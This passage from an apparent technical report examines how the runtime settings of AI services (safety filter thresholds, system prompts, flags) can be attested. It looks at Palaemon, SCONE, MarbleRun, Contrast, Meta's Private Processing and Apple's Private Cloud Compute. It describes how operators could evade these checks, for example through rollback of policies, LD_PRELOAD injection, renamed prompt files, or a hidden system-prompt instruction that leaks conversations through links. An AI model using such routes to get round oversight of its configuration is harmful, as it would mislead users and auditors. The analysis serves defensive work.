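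The strictest approach is a list of exact digests. The beta version of Tinfoil's command-line verifier lets a user specify the digest of the one release they will accept. A user who has reviewed that release, including its configuration file, knows what they are getting. But the verifier will reject the next release until the user updates the digest, even if the release only fixes a typo in a prompt.

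Users can instead name only a repository. The verifier then accepts any release with valid provenance and a recent statement that the release is still current. By default, that statement can be up to seven days old, and the release need not be the newest. Users can also require a particular version tag, with or without a digest.

A client could apply a similar rule to configuration bundles, accepting any bundle that passes the signature, target and version checks described in the previous section and also appears in a transparency log. The measured loader can enforce most of this rule. Accepting the loader's image is then enough to establish that the server can load only signed and logged bundles, even before the client has identified the one in force.

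Under such a rule, the client may accept settings that nobody outside the company has read. People can use the log to discover a bad bundle later, but only if someone looks and the contents aren't secret. With a list of digests, somebody can examine the settings before the client sends any data, but nobody could keep the list up to date with thousands of changes a day. A service could divide its settings into two groups. Clients would hold exact digests for a small, rarely changed bundle of filters, prompts and tool permissions, and apply the rule to everything else. The service would then have to prevent ordinary settings from overriding safety settings, as with TUF's delegation.

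## Can the server that hands out settings be attested?

A service that hands out settings can run in a TEE and prove what code it is running, just as a model server can. Such an attested configuration server also proves which policy it enforces. The policy lists which programs may receive which settings and who may change them, and the server checks every change and every recipient against it. With signed bundles, by contrast, the machine that distributes the settings only delivers them, and whoever holds the signing keys decides everything else.

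Engineers built these servers largely to deliver secrets, such as decryption keys, to programs running in other companies' data centres. The servers also deliver ordinary settings, because a program with the right keys can still leak the data it is supposed to protect if its settings are wrong.

### One exchange, from policy to settings

Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, describe a server called Palaemon. It runs in an enclave, the kind of TEE that Intel's SGX technology creates around a single program. Suppose an AI company uses Palaemon for `chat-api`, the service from the earlier examples. The exchange would go like this:

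1. The company connects to Palaemon and checks its attestation.
2. The company uploads a policy. This lists the accepted digests of `chat-api`'s code, the machines it may run on, its environment variables and start-up options, and its secrets.
3. A new `chat-api` server starts. Before the main program runs, a small piece of measured software creates a key pair and obtains a report that covers both the public key and the code's measurement.
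4. That software opens an encrypted connection to Palaemon using the new key, sends the report, and names the policy it wants.
5. Palaemon checks that the connection uses the key in the report, that the policy lists this code, and that the policy permits this machine.
6. Palaemon sends the settings and secrets over the same connection, and the main program starts with them.

Comparing the two keys stops an operator from forwarding a genuine server's report over a different connection to collect the secrets.

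The operator can still point the server to a different policy, because the server reads the policy's name from an unprotected environment variable. Suppose the operator writes a second policy that lists the same image but sets `OUTPUT_FILTER` to "off". Palaemon will start a server under that policy but release only that policy's secrets. If the original policy holds the private key that customers expect `chat-api` to use, the unfiltered server can't impersonate the filtered one. Palaemon builds on the SCONE platform, whose configuration service, CAS, has a similar design. SCONE identifies a policy by its name and the public key of the server that holds it, so a policy with the same name on another server doesn't match.

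Gregor and colleagues assume that attackers may control the operating system, and that any one administrator, developer or security expert may be dishonest. A policy can therefore name a board whose members must approve each change. Their threat model excludes denial of service and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

The exchange adds little delay. Attesting and configuring a program took about 15 milliseconds with Palaemon on the local network, compared with 280 to 295 milliseconds through Intel's attestation service. At a company that uses machine learning to convert handwritten documents to data, the average time per image rose from 323 to 1,202 milliseconds. That increase reflects the whole protected system, including the enclave and the encrypted files, so it can't be used to estimate how long fetching settings takes.

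### Protecting the stored policy from rollback

An operator can't read Palaemon's encrypted database but can copy the file and put the old copy back later. Suppose the policy sets the blocking threshold to 0.95 on Monday and 0.80 on Tuesday. If the operator restores Monday's file on Wednesday, it would decrypt normally, and Palaemon could pass attestation while giving every new server the looser 0.95 threshold.

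Palaemon prevents this by comparing a version number v in the database with a hardware counter c that can only go up. Say both are 7 when Palaemon starts. It raises c to 8 before accepting any request, and raises v to 8 only when it shuts down cleanly. Monday's copy, made while Palaemon was running, contains v = 7. If the operator restores it, the numbers don't match and Palaemon exits. The counter also stops an operator from running two copies of one Palaemon instance with different policies.

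Raising the counter only once per start avoids a bottleneck, since SGX's counters reached only 13 increments a second in the team's tests. But Palaemon can't tell a crash from an attack. After a power cut, v is still 7 and c is 8, so Palaemon won't restart, and another instance has to take over.

Newer processors make this harder. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that early SGX hardware included trusted counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not. A server that uses TDX or SEV needs a separate security chip or a counter service.

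*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a service that a configuration server could use to check that its stored policy is current. Several small programs in TEEs, called endorsers, each keep a digest of the latest entry in a ledger. The server would send a nonce and get back the latest digest and the nonce, signed by a majority of the endorsers. Endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier entry. Operations took under 3.2 milliseconds with storage in memory, and writes took about 30 milliseconds with Microsoft's Azure Table, so the check would hardly slow a settings change.

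A counter that rejects everything old also blocks legitimate rollbacks. Burke and colleagues built Rebound, a system that records an authorized rollback as a new version with the old contents, like version 43 in the earlier example. If version 41 turned out to be dangerous, the team could also use Rebound to mark it as permanently ineligible, so nobody could restore it in a later emergency. In tests on software releases, operations took 0.5 to 1 second per object after 100 releases. That is acceptable for occasional changes to a safety policy but slow for a company that makes several settings changes a second.

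### MarbleRun and Contrast

Edgeless Systems makes two such systems, MarbleRun and Contrast. MarbleRun can manage SGX enclaves, and Contrast manages pods on AMD and Intel processors. Each has a server called the Coordinator and a policy file called the manifest.

A MarbleRun manifest contains the settings themselves. According to Edgeless Systems' *Defining a manifest*, it lists the permitted software packages and the files, environment variables and command-line arguments for each program. The Coordinator sends each program its settings after the program's initial attestation. The manifest can identify a package by its exact digest, which rules out updates, or by its vendor's signing key, product number and security version.

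The manifest also determines how much anyone can change later. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest and deployment updates* describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What can change | Whom customers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Nothing | Nobody else, once they have audited the manifest |
| Updatable packages | Versions of named packages | The packages' vendors |
| Fully updatable | The whole manifest | The user who may update it |
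| Multi-party | The whole manifest, after a group agrees | Enough members of the group to block a bad change |

The last two require MarbleRun's Enterprise edition. An AI company that kept its filter threshold in the manifest would need one of them to change the threshold without starting a new deployment.

Engineers can also change a setting without changing the manifest. A manifest can declare a secret that an authorized user uploads later, and the secret can contain any data. If engineers stored the threshold that way, a customer reading the manifest would learn that a threshold exists but not its value. Tinfoil's configuration file also omits the value when it lists an environment variable only by name. Edgeless Systems' *Coordinator client API* notes that the manifest, digest and signature it returns stay the same after a package update, so a customer who compared only those values would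 miss that change too.

Contrast's manifest holds digests of the permitted configurations instead of the settings themselves. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* explains that Contrast identifies each permitted pod by the hash of its initdata, the measured start-up configuration described in the previous section. The Coordinator issues a certificate only to a pod whose attestation matches the manifest. If a cluster administrator changes an environment variable that the pod's policy fixes, the pod can't get a certificate for the altered configuration.

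Changing a setting in Contrast therefore means changing the manifest and restarting the affected services. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* explains that the program that fetches certificates exits after start-up and doesn't pick up later updates. The Coordinator also creates a new certificate authority for each update. Services with the new certificates refuse connections from services with the old ones, so a pod with outdated settings can't keep working with updated pods. But the restarts make Contrast a poor fit for a filter that a team needs to tighten within seconds. MarbleRun and Palaemon also deliver settings at start-up. To support hot reload, an attested server would need to keep a connection open to a measured loader like the one in the previous section.

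### What attestation adds to a signed bundle

The most useful thing an attested settings server adds to signed bundles is that it can deliver settings and secrets together. If the AI company encrypts its model weights, the attested server can send a new model server the decryption key in the same message as the filter settings. An operator who blocks that message leaves the model server without a usable model. A model server that relies only on signed bundles might instead start with defaults from the source code and answer questions with them.

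The attested server can also enforce finer rules than a signature check. Anyone with a bundle's signing key can sign any settings that the key covers. A MarbleRun manifest can let one user update the front end and another write only certain secrets, and the Coordinator enforces both rules. SCONE gives access to a policy only to clients that prove they hold a key named in it, and an administrator of the configuration server can't override this restriction.

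Attested code can also prevent honest mistakes. Suppose two engineers start from the same policy. One tightens a filter, and the other then uploads a version with a new timeout and the old filter value, which silently undoes the first change. SCONE requires every update to include the previous policy's hash, so it would reject the second upload. Contrast offers a similar check, but the user has to ask for it.

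Finally, the server can keep one record of every change. Contrast's Coordinator keeps a history of manifests that customers can check when they verify a deployment. Burke and colleagues argue that an application's own log is weaker evidence, because a faulty or malicious application could omit or reorder entries. Their reference monitor, the attested component that handles every change, records each one with who requested it and why.

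Keeping a single record doesn't guarantee that everyone sees the same one. As with the two bundles numbered 42, the AI company could send one customer to a second deployment with a looser policy, and both deployments would pass attestation. The customer has to know which deployment is the right one. MarbleRun's command-line tool helps by checking the Coordinator's attestation and then saving its certificate, according to Edgeless Systems' *Setting a manifest*. The saved certificate doesn't help a customer who reached the wrong deployment on the first visit.

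### What an attested server costs

Any cache can deliver a signed bundle, but a new program can't start without a working attested server. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* says that Contrast runs a single Coordinator by default. If it restarts, even for routine maintenance, someone must recover it manually. According to Edgeless Systems' *Recover Contrast Coordinator*, new workloads wait in the start-up phase until the Coordinator is recovered. Recovery also replaces the certificate authority, so the operator should then restart existing workloads. Running at least three Coordinators lets a restarted one recover from the others automatically.

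SCONE's *Configuration* warns that the key that encrypts the SCONE database normally works only on the machine that created it. This protects the database from thieves, but if that machine fails and the owner has made no backup, all the stored policies and secrets are lost.

The server also adds code that everyone must trust. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* lists seven flaws from 2025 and 2026. In one, a recovering Coordinator didn't verify the secret seed it received. An attacker could start a Coordinator with an acceptable manifest and their own seed, then redirect traffic to it. Attestation alone would not have exposed such an attack, because the code and manifest were both acceptable. The owner could have detected it by comparing the root certificate with the earlier one.

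Another of these flaws came from an ordinary setting, the log level. At the default level, Contrast wrote workload secrets to Kubernetes logs, where people without permission to see the secrets might read them.

A customer can check that a closed-source server has the expected measurement but has to take the vendor's word for what the code does. Sardar (2024), in *Can RATS Architecture Help in Security Analysis of Attestation Frameworks*, described SCONE's attestation as closed-source and under-specified. By contrast, Angel and colleagues kept Nimble's trusted part small and proved mathematically that its core protocol meets its safety specification.

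### Who checks the server's own settings?

The configuration server's policy is also configuration. If a Coordinator's attestation covered only its code, two Coordinators with the same measurement could enforce different manifests, just as servers A and B in the first section ran the same image with different filter settings. Another attested server could hand out the Coordinator's manifest, but that server would need a policy too, so each design has to stop this regress somewhere.

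Palaemon has no configuration options that could weaken its protection of clients' data, so its measurement is enough to establish how it handles that data. A client can check the measurement directly or accept a certificate from an authority that runs in a separate enclave. The authority's list of acceptable Palaemon measurements is part of its program, so changing the list also changes the authority's measurement. A policy board approves updates to the authority. Palaemon's own code and settings thus depend on hardware and this board, while each client's policy depends on the client's key and any board the client has chosen.

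SCONE divides the server's settings into two groups. The operator controls file paths and network addresses, which attestation doesn't cover. The owner attests the server and then supplies the sensitive settings, which the server stores in its encrypted database. This works only if the operator's settings are harmless, and the database path may not be. An operator could point the server at an old copy of the database, so the server still needs rollback protection.

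In Edgeless Systems' Contrast, the regress stops at the first manifest. The company says workloads don't start until the owner has attested the Coordinator and set a valid manifest. Customers then check the Coordinator's attestation together with the manifest. If the manifest lists no owner key, nobody can update it, and a customer can read it once and keep its digest. If it lists several owner keys, the holder of any one can replace the whole manifest, so a customer must trust all the holders or check again after each update.

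Trustee, an open-source verifier and key server, ends the chain of attestation by relying on a trusted machine. Arm describes Trustee's components as running "on the trusted side". A company could run Trustee on its own premises to protect itself from a cloud provider, but that wouldn't reassure customers who distrust the company.

All the attested designs depend on hardware, because a verifier has to trust the chip maker's signing key. Designs that use hardware counters for rollback protection also depend on those counters.

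For an AI service, the owner is usually the company whose behaviour customers want to check. If the company alone can change the policy, customers get better evidence of what it did but little protection against a bad change. They get more protection if the safety settings are immutable or an outside party must approve changes.

Contrast's recovery process weakens this protection further. According to Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*, the Coordinator generates a secret seed, derives its root certificate key and history-signing key from it, and returns an encrypted copy of the seed to the user. Whoever holds the matching private key can decrypt it. Edgeless Systems says to treat the deployment as compromised if the seed leaks. An AI company with the seed could presumably sign certificates for a server outside any TEE, or sign a false history. Yet Edgeless Systems' *Security overview*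 says that the workload owner looks after the seed and that customers don't necessarily need to trust this owner. If the owner is dishonest, customers are probably protected only if an independent party keeps the private key.

### Is there an attested flag service?

We found no commercial flag service that offers attestation of its own servers, although a vendor could offer it privately. The closest commercial product we found was Anjuna's plugin for Vault, a widely used secrets store. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes how to set the values that the plugin accepts when it verifies confidential containers. The plugin controls access to secrets but doesn't evaluate flags.

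A company could keep its existing flag service and put a small attested relay in front of it. The relay would fetch the rules, reject any outside approved limits, record the rest, and pass them to the measured loader on each server. Customers could then verify the limits without trusting the flag vendor. The relay couldn't show who had edited a rule in the vendor's console, so the company would still need separate evidence of that.

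Such a relay could forward signed bundles, combining the two approaches. The table compares each approach used alone. In the table, the signed bundles have a version, a target and an expiry, and the attested server protects its stored policy from rollback.

| | Signed bundle | Attested configuration server |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters settings during delivery | The signature check fails | The encrypted, attested connection prevents it |
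| Someone replays old settings to a new server | The new server may accept them until they expire | The configuration server sends its current policy |
| Unapproved code requests secrets | The signature doesn't prevent this | The configuration server refuses |
| A thief steals a key | The thief can sign anything that key covers | The thief can change whatever the policy lets that key's owner change |
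| Delay | A local signature check; running servers can reload | About 15 milliseconds at start-up in Palaemon's tests; Contrast needs a restart for each change |
| Point of failure | The signing service, once existing bundles expire | The configuration server, whenever a program starts |
| What an outsider can check | That the company signed these settings | The configuration server's code and policy, and sometimes its history, but not values stored as secrets |

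## How do Meta's and Apple's private AI services treat runtime settings?

Meta and Apple run AI services that aim to keep users' requests secret from the companies themselves. In both, a phone checks a server's attestation before sending any data. But both services depend on settings outside their measured software, and a known security flaw in each came from such settings.

Meta's service, Private Processing, handles tasks such as summarizing unread WhatsApp messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version dated 20 October 2026) describes the design. A program called the Orchestrator receives each request and passes it to servers that run the models. All these programs run in confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that each hold a whole operating system.

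### What Meta loads after the launch measurement

The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains the main file system's digest and checks the main file system against it before use. Everything else arrives later, including the application, the models and the system prompts.

The host places these files in a folder that it shares with the virtual machine. It supplies each file with a transparency proof, a short record of the file's digest, the time and the kind of file. Cloudflare, which keeps Meta's transparency log, signs the proof. Measured software inside the virtual machine hashes the file and accepts it only if the digest matches the one in a valid proof.

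An attestation agent then collects all the proofs in a bundle. When a phone connects, the agent requests a hardware report whose report data covers the bundle and the connection key. Every attestation therefore identifies the software the machine started with and the prompts and other files it loaded after boot.

The phone holds Cloudflare's public key and a policy specifying which kinds of file need a proof, but no list of acceptable prompts. This is the second approach from the earlier discussion of verifiers, in which the client accepts anything that satisfies a rule. Meta can therefore change a prompt without releasing a new version of WhatsApp or a new virtual machine image. The phone checks only the Orchestrator, which checks the model servers.

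Application code is less flexible because the machine loads its application container once, at boot, and must be reset to load a different version. Meta cites the time-of-check to time-of-use gap as a reason for this rule. To update the code, Meta launches new machines, sends new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. The white paper states the rule only for containers, so it is less clear whether a running machine can load a new prompt.

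Some files change while a machine runs. Each machine opens two channels to its host at boot. The first closes before any client request arrives, and the second stays open for the life of the machine to carry files that need refreshing, such as the list of revoked artifacts. Software inside the machine validates each file before copying it into memory. The program at the machine's end of this second channel is part of the measured image, which Meta has committed to releasing to eligible researchers, so they could examine which files the program accepts.

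### Which settings have their own log entries

Meta divides the log into namespaces, one for each kind of artifact. This lets Meta release a prompt separately from the code and lets researchers see which changed. The table lists the namespaces most relevant to settings, without their common prefix, `prod.pc.`.

| Namespace | Contents | Can outside researchers examine the contents? |
|---|---|---|
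| `orchestrator.container` | The application | Yes, if Meta considers them eligible |
| `revocation_list` | Withdrawn artifacts | Yes, if Meta considers them eligible |
| `orchestrator.prompt` | System prompts | No, Meta keeps them private |
| `predictor.llm` | The model | No, Meta keeps it private |
| `orchestrator.integrity_rules` | Thresholds for integrity checks | Unclear |
| `orchestrator.soma_blobs` | A database for integrity checks | Unclear |
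| `orchestrator.trending_topics` | A list of trending topics | Unclear |

The last three are unclear because Meta classifies artifacts as public or private by type, and a file of thresholds doesn't obviously belong to any of its five types: binaries, revocation lists, models, system prompts and the identities of authorized machines. The coverage is still unusually broad, since most of the services discussed so far either leave such values unmeasured or need a new launch measurement to change them.

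Meta builds some settings into the virtual machine image. For example, a text log can leave the virtual machine only if it matches a pattern on an approved list, which is part of the image. To export a new kind of log message, an engineer has to change the code, pass review and release an image with a new digest. The slower process is reasonable because a careless pattern could expose users' messages.

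Meta says that all "security-critical, externally loaded artifacts" have log entries. Meta decides which artifacts are security-critical, so the strength of this claim depends on Meta's judgement.

### What outsiders can learn about a prompt

To change a prompt, Meta archives the new version, sends its digest to Cloudflare, receives a signature and deploys the prompt with its proof. Outsiders can fetch the log's entries and see when a new prompt appeared, but they can't read it.

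If Grok's servers had required proofs like these in May 2025, the employee who changed its prompt at 3:15 a.m. would first have needed a signature from the log's keeper. Outsiders could then have dated the change from the log. They still couldn't have read the new instruction, but anyone with an exact leaked copy of the prompt file could have hashed it and looked for the digest in the log. Without such a log, nobody could confirm whether the text that Grok 4 Heavy printed was its real prompt.

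Meta hired two security firms to examine the service before launch. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the reviews, which took the security consultancy NCC Group 115 person-days. The reviewers read the three system prompts then in use. One was for summarizing long conversations, one was for summarizing short conversations, and the third instructed a second model to check the summaries. The two summarizing prompts were templates, each with a single gap for the user's messages. The reviewers found all three prompts suitable for their tasks and saw no sign that they were open to subtle manipulation.

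That finding covers only the prompts as they stood in the first half of 2025. A later prompt has a different digest, and the old review doesn't apply to it. Bakos Lang and colleagues therefore recommended a precise framework for repeated reviews. They also suggested publishing the code that puts prompts into the virtual machine, and leaving copies of the private files with a third party who could establish exactly what had been running if someone later raised a concern.

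A private prompt can affect privacy even though it contains no code. The reviewers considered an attack in which Meta adds text to a user's request, telling the model to put a link in the summary that would leak the conversation when the user clicked it. They ruled this out because any change to the program would be visible in the attestation. But a system prompt could contain the same instruction. The prompt would pass every automatic check once Cloudflare had signed its digest, and only someone allowed to read it could find the problem.

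Meta has since added web search, which makes the prompt's wording matter more. The model writes a search query from the user's request and the conversation, and the machine sends the query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta relies on the model and its prompts to keep unnecessary details out of the query. Firm limits of 100 characters per query and five queries per request mean that at most 500 characters can leave this way per request. Users can see the queries and can turn web search off.

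### How far the log can be trusted

Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of all the entries into a single root digest, as dm-verity does with the blocks of a disk. The log's keeper publishes the root. With a few intermediate digests, anyone can then check that an entry is in the log and that a later version of the log still contains every earlier entry. If the keeper removes an entry, the new root will fail the second check.

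Meta's log, by contrast, is described in a footnote to the white paper as "a simple log maintained by a third party". Cloudflare's signature establishes that Cloudflare signed a digest, but users have to trust Cloudflare to show everyone the same entry. Bakos Lang and colleagues objected to the term "inclusion proof" in Meta's documents because it usually refers to a check against a Merkle tree. The third version of the white paper still uses the term in its discussion of threats.

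The other review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), was written for the security firm Trail of Bits. It raised the same problem of relying on one company to be honest, and listed it as informational and unresolved. Meta replied that two separate parties would have to cooperate to defeat the system, and that future versions would let people verify the log cryptographically.

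Users have one way to look for a secret entry. WhatsApp can produce a report of a user's exchanges with the service, including the Cloudflare signatures and their times, namespaces and sequence numbers. A researcher could use the report to check whether any of these signatures are missing from the public log. The reports are off by default, so this works only for people who turned them on beforehand.

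### How long old settings stay valid

Each namespace has its own expiry period, which roughly matches how often Meta releases that kind of artifact. Virtual machine images come out weekly and expire after some weeks (three, according to Hess and colleagues), while models can remain valid for months. Hess and colleagues had suggested an expiry period of 24 hours, with Meta obtaining a new signature for every artifact daily.

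Meta added a revocation list for artifacts it needs to withdraw sooner. It publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. The agent includes the list in its attestation, and the phone will not connect if anything the machine has loaded is on the list.

A hostile host could withhold the newest list, which is the freeze attack described earlier. The same formula applies, with E = 24 hours and R = 3 hours. After Meta revokes a dangerous prompt, the host could keep using it for 21 to 24 hours. In exchange, the service could keep running through an outage of nearly 21 hours at the publisher. Elsewhere the white paper says revocation lists are "refreshed daily". A machine that fetched a list only once a day would sometimes hold an expired one, so the machines probably fetch it more often.

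Meta also protects the clock that these expiry checks depend on. AMD's processors give each virtual machine a time counter that the host cannot influence, and Meta's software sets it at boot from an authenticated time server. The phone also sends its own time, and the server uses the later of the two. The host therefore can't use a slow clock to make an expired artifact pass, though a phone with a fast clock might cause a valid one to fail.

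### The settings file that nobody measured

Several of the protections above are repairs Meta made after the Trail of Bits review. Six consultants conducted the review in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. By August, Meta had resolved 16 issues, including six of the high-severity ones, and partly resolved four. The other eight, all of low or informational severity, remained unresolved.

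The finding most relevant to runtime settings, TOB-WAPI-13, is that the service loaded environment variables after the measurement. The variables came from a file on a virtual disk that the host attached to the machine at start-up. The disk also held certificates and transparency proofs. Nothing measured the disk or checked the file's contents.

Environment variables can change which code a program runs. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library for the system to load into a program before any other. A Meta employee with access to the host could have set that variable and put a malicious library on the same disk. The library would have run with full privileges inside the virtual machine and could have copied users' messages.

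The machine would still have passed attestation, because every byte in the launch measurement was unchanged. Unlike the flag in the earlier example of servers A and B, which selected between behaviours already in the code, this setting could introduce behaviour that the code did not contain. Even a perfect review of the image would therefore have missed it. Hess and colleagues rated the issue as high severity and medium difficulty.

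Meta fixed the flaw by validating the file rather than measuring it. The machine now accepts only a fixed set of variable names, which excludes the variable that loads a library. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes, so an attacker can't write a full file path, which needs slashes. Trail of Bits's summary instead describes a character check and an explicit check for dangerous variables. A fixed set of permitted names is safer than a list of dangerous ones, which blocks only the names somebody thought to include.

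Meta took the opposite approach to another unmeasured input from the same review, the ACPI tables. These tables describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs that it runs. The host supplied the tables and the launch measurement did not cover them, so a hostile host could have used them to read or alter the machine's memory. AMD had recommended including the tables in measured boot. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks them against an expected digest, which is now part of the launch measurement.

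### What validation proves

A validated input can still have any value that the rule permits. Meta's permitted list has 65 characters, so a single variable can take about 65⁵⁰ values, or more than 10⁹⁰. The attestation is the same for all of them. It does establish that the image contains the validation code, and therefore that the host supplied a value that the code accepts.

That repair is enough to stop the attack in TOB-WAPI-13, which needed a forbidden variable. It would not protect a setting like the output filter, because both `on` and `off` would pass. Blocking thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 would also both pass, since each contains only digits and a dot. Nothing suggests that Meta kept such settings in this file, since the affected programs set up connections for diagnostic data and other internal traffic. But if an AI company used the same repair for a file of safety settings, unsafe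 values could still pass.

Validation could protect a threshold if the rule also limited its value, as in the earlier example of a maximum written into the code. The guarantee would then depend on someone having chosen a sensible limit.

The table compares these two methods with the transparency proofs that Meta uses for prompts.

| | Measuring | Validating | Logging with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
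| What the server or verifier requires | Exact contents | Contents that obey a rule | Exact contents that the log's keeper has signed |
| What an outsider learns | The digest of the contents | That the contents obey the rule | The digest, and when the keeper signed it |
| What a new value needs | A new reference value | Nothing, if the rule allows it | A new log entry |
| How a bad value gets through | A verifier approves the digest without examining the contents | The rule permits the value | Nobody outside the company can read the logged file |

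Validating the format and treating the contents as hostile makes sense for values that differ between machines. The same virtual disk, for example, carried each machine's name and network address. If the launch measurement covered those, every machine would have a different digest, and verifiers would need thousands of reference values that were irrelevant to privacy.

Settings that seem harmless can still affect security, though. The disk also supplied the configuration for the program that sets the machine's clock, a file that someone listing the settings that protect users' messages might leave out. Once Meta added expiry periods, whether an old, vulnerable image was still accepted depended on the clock, which may be why Meta is so careful about the time in the current design.

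### Proofs that nobody enforced

In three other findings, the prompts or other loaded files had digests and signatures, but the software around them did not use these properly.

In the simplest case, one service verified the proofs for private files, such as prompts and models, during start-up. Engineers had intended the main program to wait for this verification to succeed. When the reviewers altered a file so that it no longer matched its digest, the verification service printed an error and stopped, but the main program started anyway. Users could not detect this. Meta corrected the dependency between the two services, and a later test confirmed that the main program now does not start if verification fails.

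A test with only valid inputs would never reveal this fault, because the program starts either way. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which engineers supply bad inputs and confirm that the system rejects them. A team with a signed configuration bundle could change one byte of it and check that the server keeps its old settings.

One high-severity finding was that phones and servers checked Cloudflare's signature but ignored the namespace in the proof. An engineer could have logged a malicious image in a test namespace that nobody watched and used the resulting proof in production. This is the wrong-destination problem from the discussion of signed bundles. Phones now accept only namespaces on a trusted list. Hess and colleagues advised going further and requiring a specific type of server for each request, and the current white paper describes separate policies for each service.

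The third finding affected the digests of prompts directly. Meta stored each private artifact as a directory of files. To compute its digest, the software hashed each file, arranged the results in order of filename, and hashed them together:

digest = H(H(file 1) || H(file 2))

The digest did not cover the filenames. At the time, one artifact contained `summarize_long_conversations.json` and `summarize_short_conversations.json`. If someone renamed the first file to `ignored.json` and gave its old name to the second, the contents would stay in the same order, so the digest would not change and the proof would remain valid. But the service would now summarize long conversations with the prompt for short ones.

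Mixing up two approved prompts does little harm. The reviewers described a more worrying case, in which an artifact contains an extra file with no apparent use. Outside reviewers might pay little attention to that file, and an engineer could later rename the files so that the service reads the extra one. Packing the directory into a single archive that includes the file names would solve the problem.

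Meta had not made that change when the review ended. It replied that private artifacts can't introduce unmeasured code, and that its code review and access controls made the attack less feasible. The first point addresses the danger the reviewers emphasized, a malicious file taking control of the machine, but not a file that gives the model different instructions. The reviewers rated the issue as low severity, which seems fair for a summarizing tool with no access to anything else. I would rate it higher for an AI agent whose prompts and tool permissions shared a directory.

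The NCC Group review also listed a low-risk finding that configuration parameters were missing from the attestation report, which Meta fixed. Two teams working in the same period both found settings that attestation had missed, although attestation was a central goal of the system's design.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. Its servers, called nodes, use Apple's own chips. In its 2024 announcement, Apple said a node runs only code that Apple has signed and measured. A user's device encrypts its request so that only nodes running publicly logged software can read it.

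Under these rules, an attacker who copies a new program onto a node can't run it without Apple's signature. But a signed program may read a settings file, and the rules don't control the data in that file. Apple's Security Guide for the service, as listed in July 2026, has pages on runtime configuration and the components that use it.

The flaw CVE-2026-20685 shows how this distinction can matter. Files on a node's writable data volume could change how a logging service behaved without changing the node's software attestation. The logging program was still the one Apple had signed, so a verifier comparing software measurements would have found nothing wrong.

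Such a gap matters for logging. Apple said in its 2024 announcement that only logs and metrics specified in advance can leave a node, a restriction meant to keep user data from leaking through the tools engineers use to monitor the service. A change to the logging service could therefore weaken this protection without any change to the model or the network.

The testing took place in Apple's research environment, which lets outsiders run the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers control the whole machine and can change its files in ways that an attacker on a production node might not be able to. The result is therefore good evidence that the attestation didn't reflect the changed behaviour, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have put such files on one of Apple's own servers.

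Restarting a node may also limit the danger in production. According to the 2024 announcement, a node creates new random encryption keys for its data volume at every restart and keeps no copy of the old ones, so files that an attacker wrote before a restart would be unreadable afterwards. The attacker would have to regain access after each restart or influence whatever process writes settings to the volume at start-up.

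### How the two designs differ

Both flaws arose because a measured program trusted a file that the attestation didn't cover. In Meta's service, the file could bring in new code, whereas the Apple flaw concerned the behaviour of an existing service. Restricting which code may run helps against the first kind of change but not the second.

Meta's treatment of log filters would prevent one version of the Apple problem. Because the filters are part of the virtual machine's image, a file that arrives later can't replace them unless some other fault makes that possible. But Meta has to release a new image to correct a filter, even in an emergency.

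Meta allows later changes to prompts and thresholds but requires a public digest of each one. The digest gives users evidence of exactly which file the server loaded, but they have to trust Meta, Cloudflare and any private reviewers about its contents. Apple publishes software that researchers can run and probe themselves, so their testing could expose a gap that measurements alone would not reveal. Neither arrangement lets ordinary users judge whether a particular prompt or threshold is good.

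It is unclear how Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service announced in November 2025, treats settings that change after start-up. Unless its attestation covers those settings, or the code that limits them, users can draw conclusions only about the software.

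## Can experiments and per-user flags be attested?

A server can attest the rule set behind an experiment in the same way as any other settings, but a user who knows the rule set's digest still doesn't know which value the server used for their request. A fixed setting such as a timeout has one value at a time. An experiment gives different values to different requests at the same moment, so the setting is really a function:

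value = f(rule set, context)

If a customer asks which system prompt the service is running, the accurate answer may be "the new one for a tenth of users and the old one for everyone else". To establish what happened to one request, the customer needs the rule set, the context (information about the request, such as the user's identifier and country), and evidence that the server applied the rules to that context.

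### Working out a user's group

Suppose `chat-api` tests a new system prompt on 10% of its users. The rule set contains a salt, a fixed value that keeps this experiment's groups independent of the groups in other experiments, and sorts users into buckets:

bucket = H(salt || user) mod 1000

A user's bucket is the hash mod 1000, which is the last three decimal digits of the hash. Users in buckets 0 to 99 get the new prompt. If the hash for `user-2041` ends in 047, that user is in bucket 47 and gets the new prompt, while a user in bucket 612, such as `user-3310` with a hash ending in 612, keeps the old one. Every server always computes the same bucket for a given user. If the team widens the test to 20%, buckets 100 to 199 join and nobody else changes group.

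Real flag software works in much the same way. According to Harness' *ensure a consistent user experience*, each flag has a random seed, which the company's libraries combine with the user's identifier to choose one of 100 buckets. In docs.rs' *growthbook-rust 0.0.5*, a library for the GrowthBook platform, one version of the hash has 1,000 possible results and another has 10,000. *Implementing a random by ID flag type* shows code that hashes the flag's name with an account identifier and takes the result mod 1000.

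A user who has the salt, the rule and the exact identifier that the service used can repeat this calculation themselves and check whether they belonged in the new group. GrowthBook's *Build Your Own SDK* publishes its platform's hashing rules and over 400 tests that every library must pass, so an independent program should get the same answer as the server.

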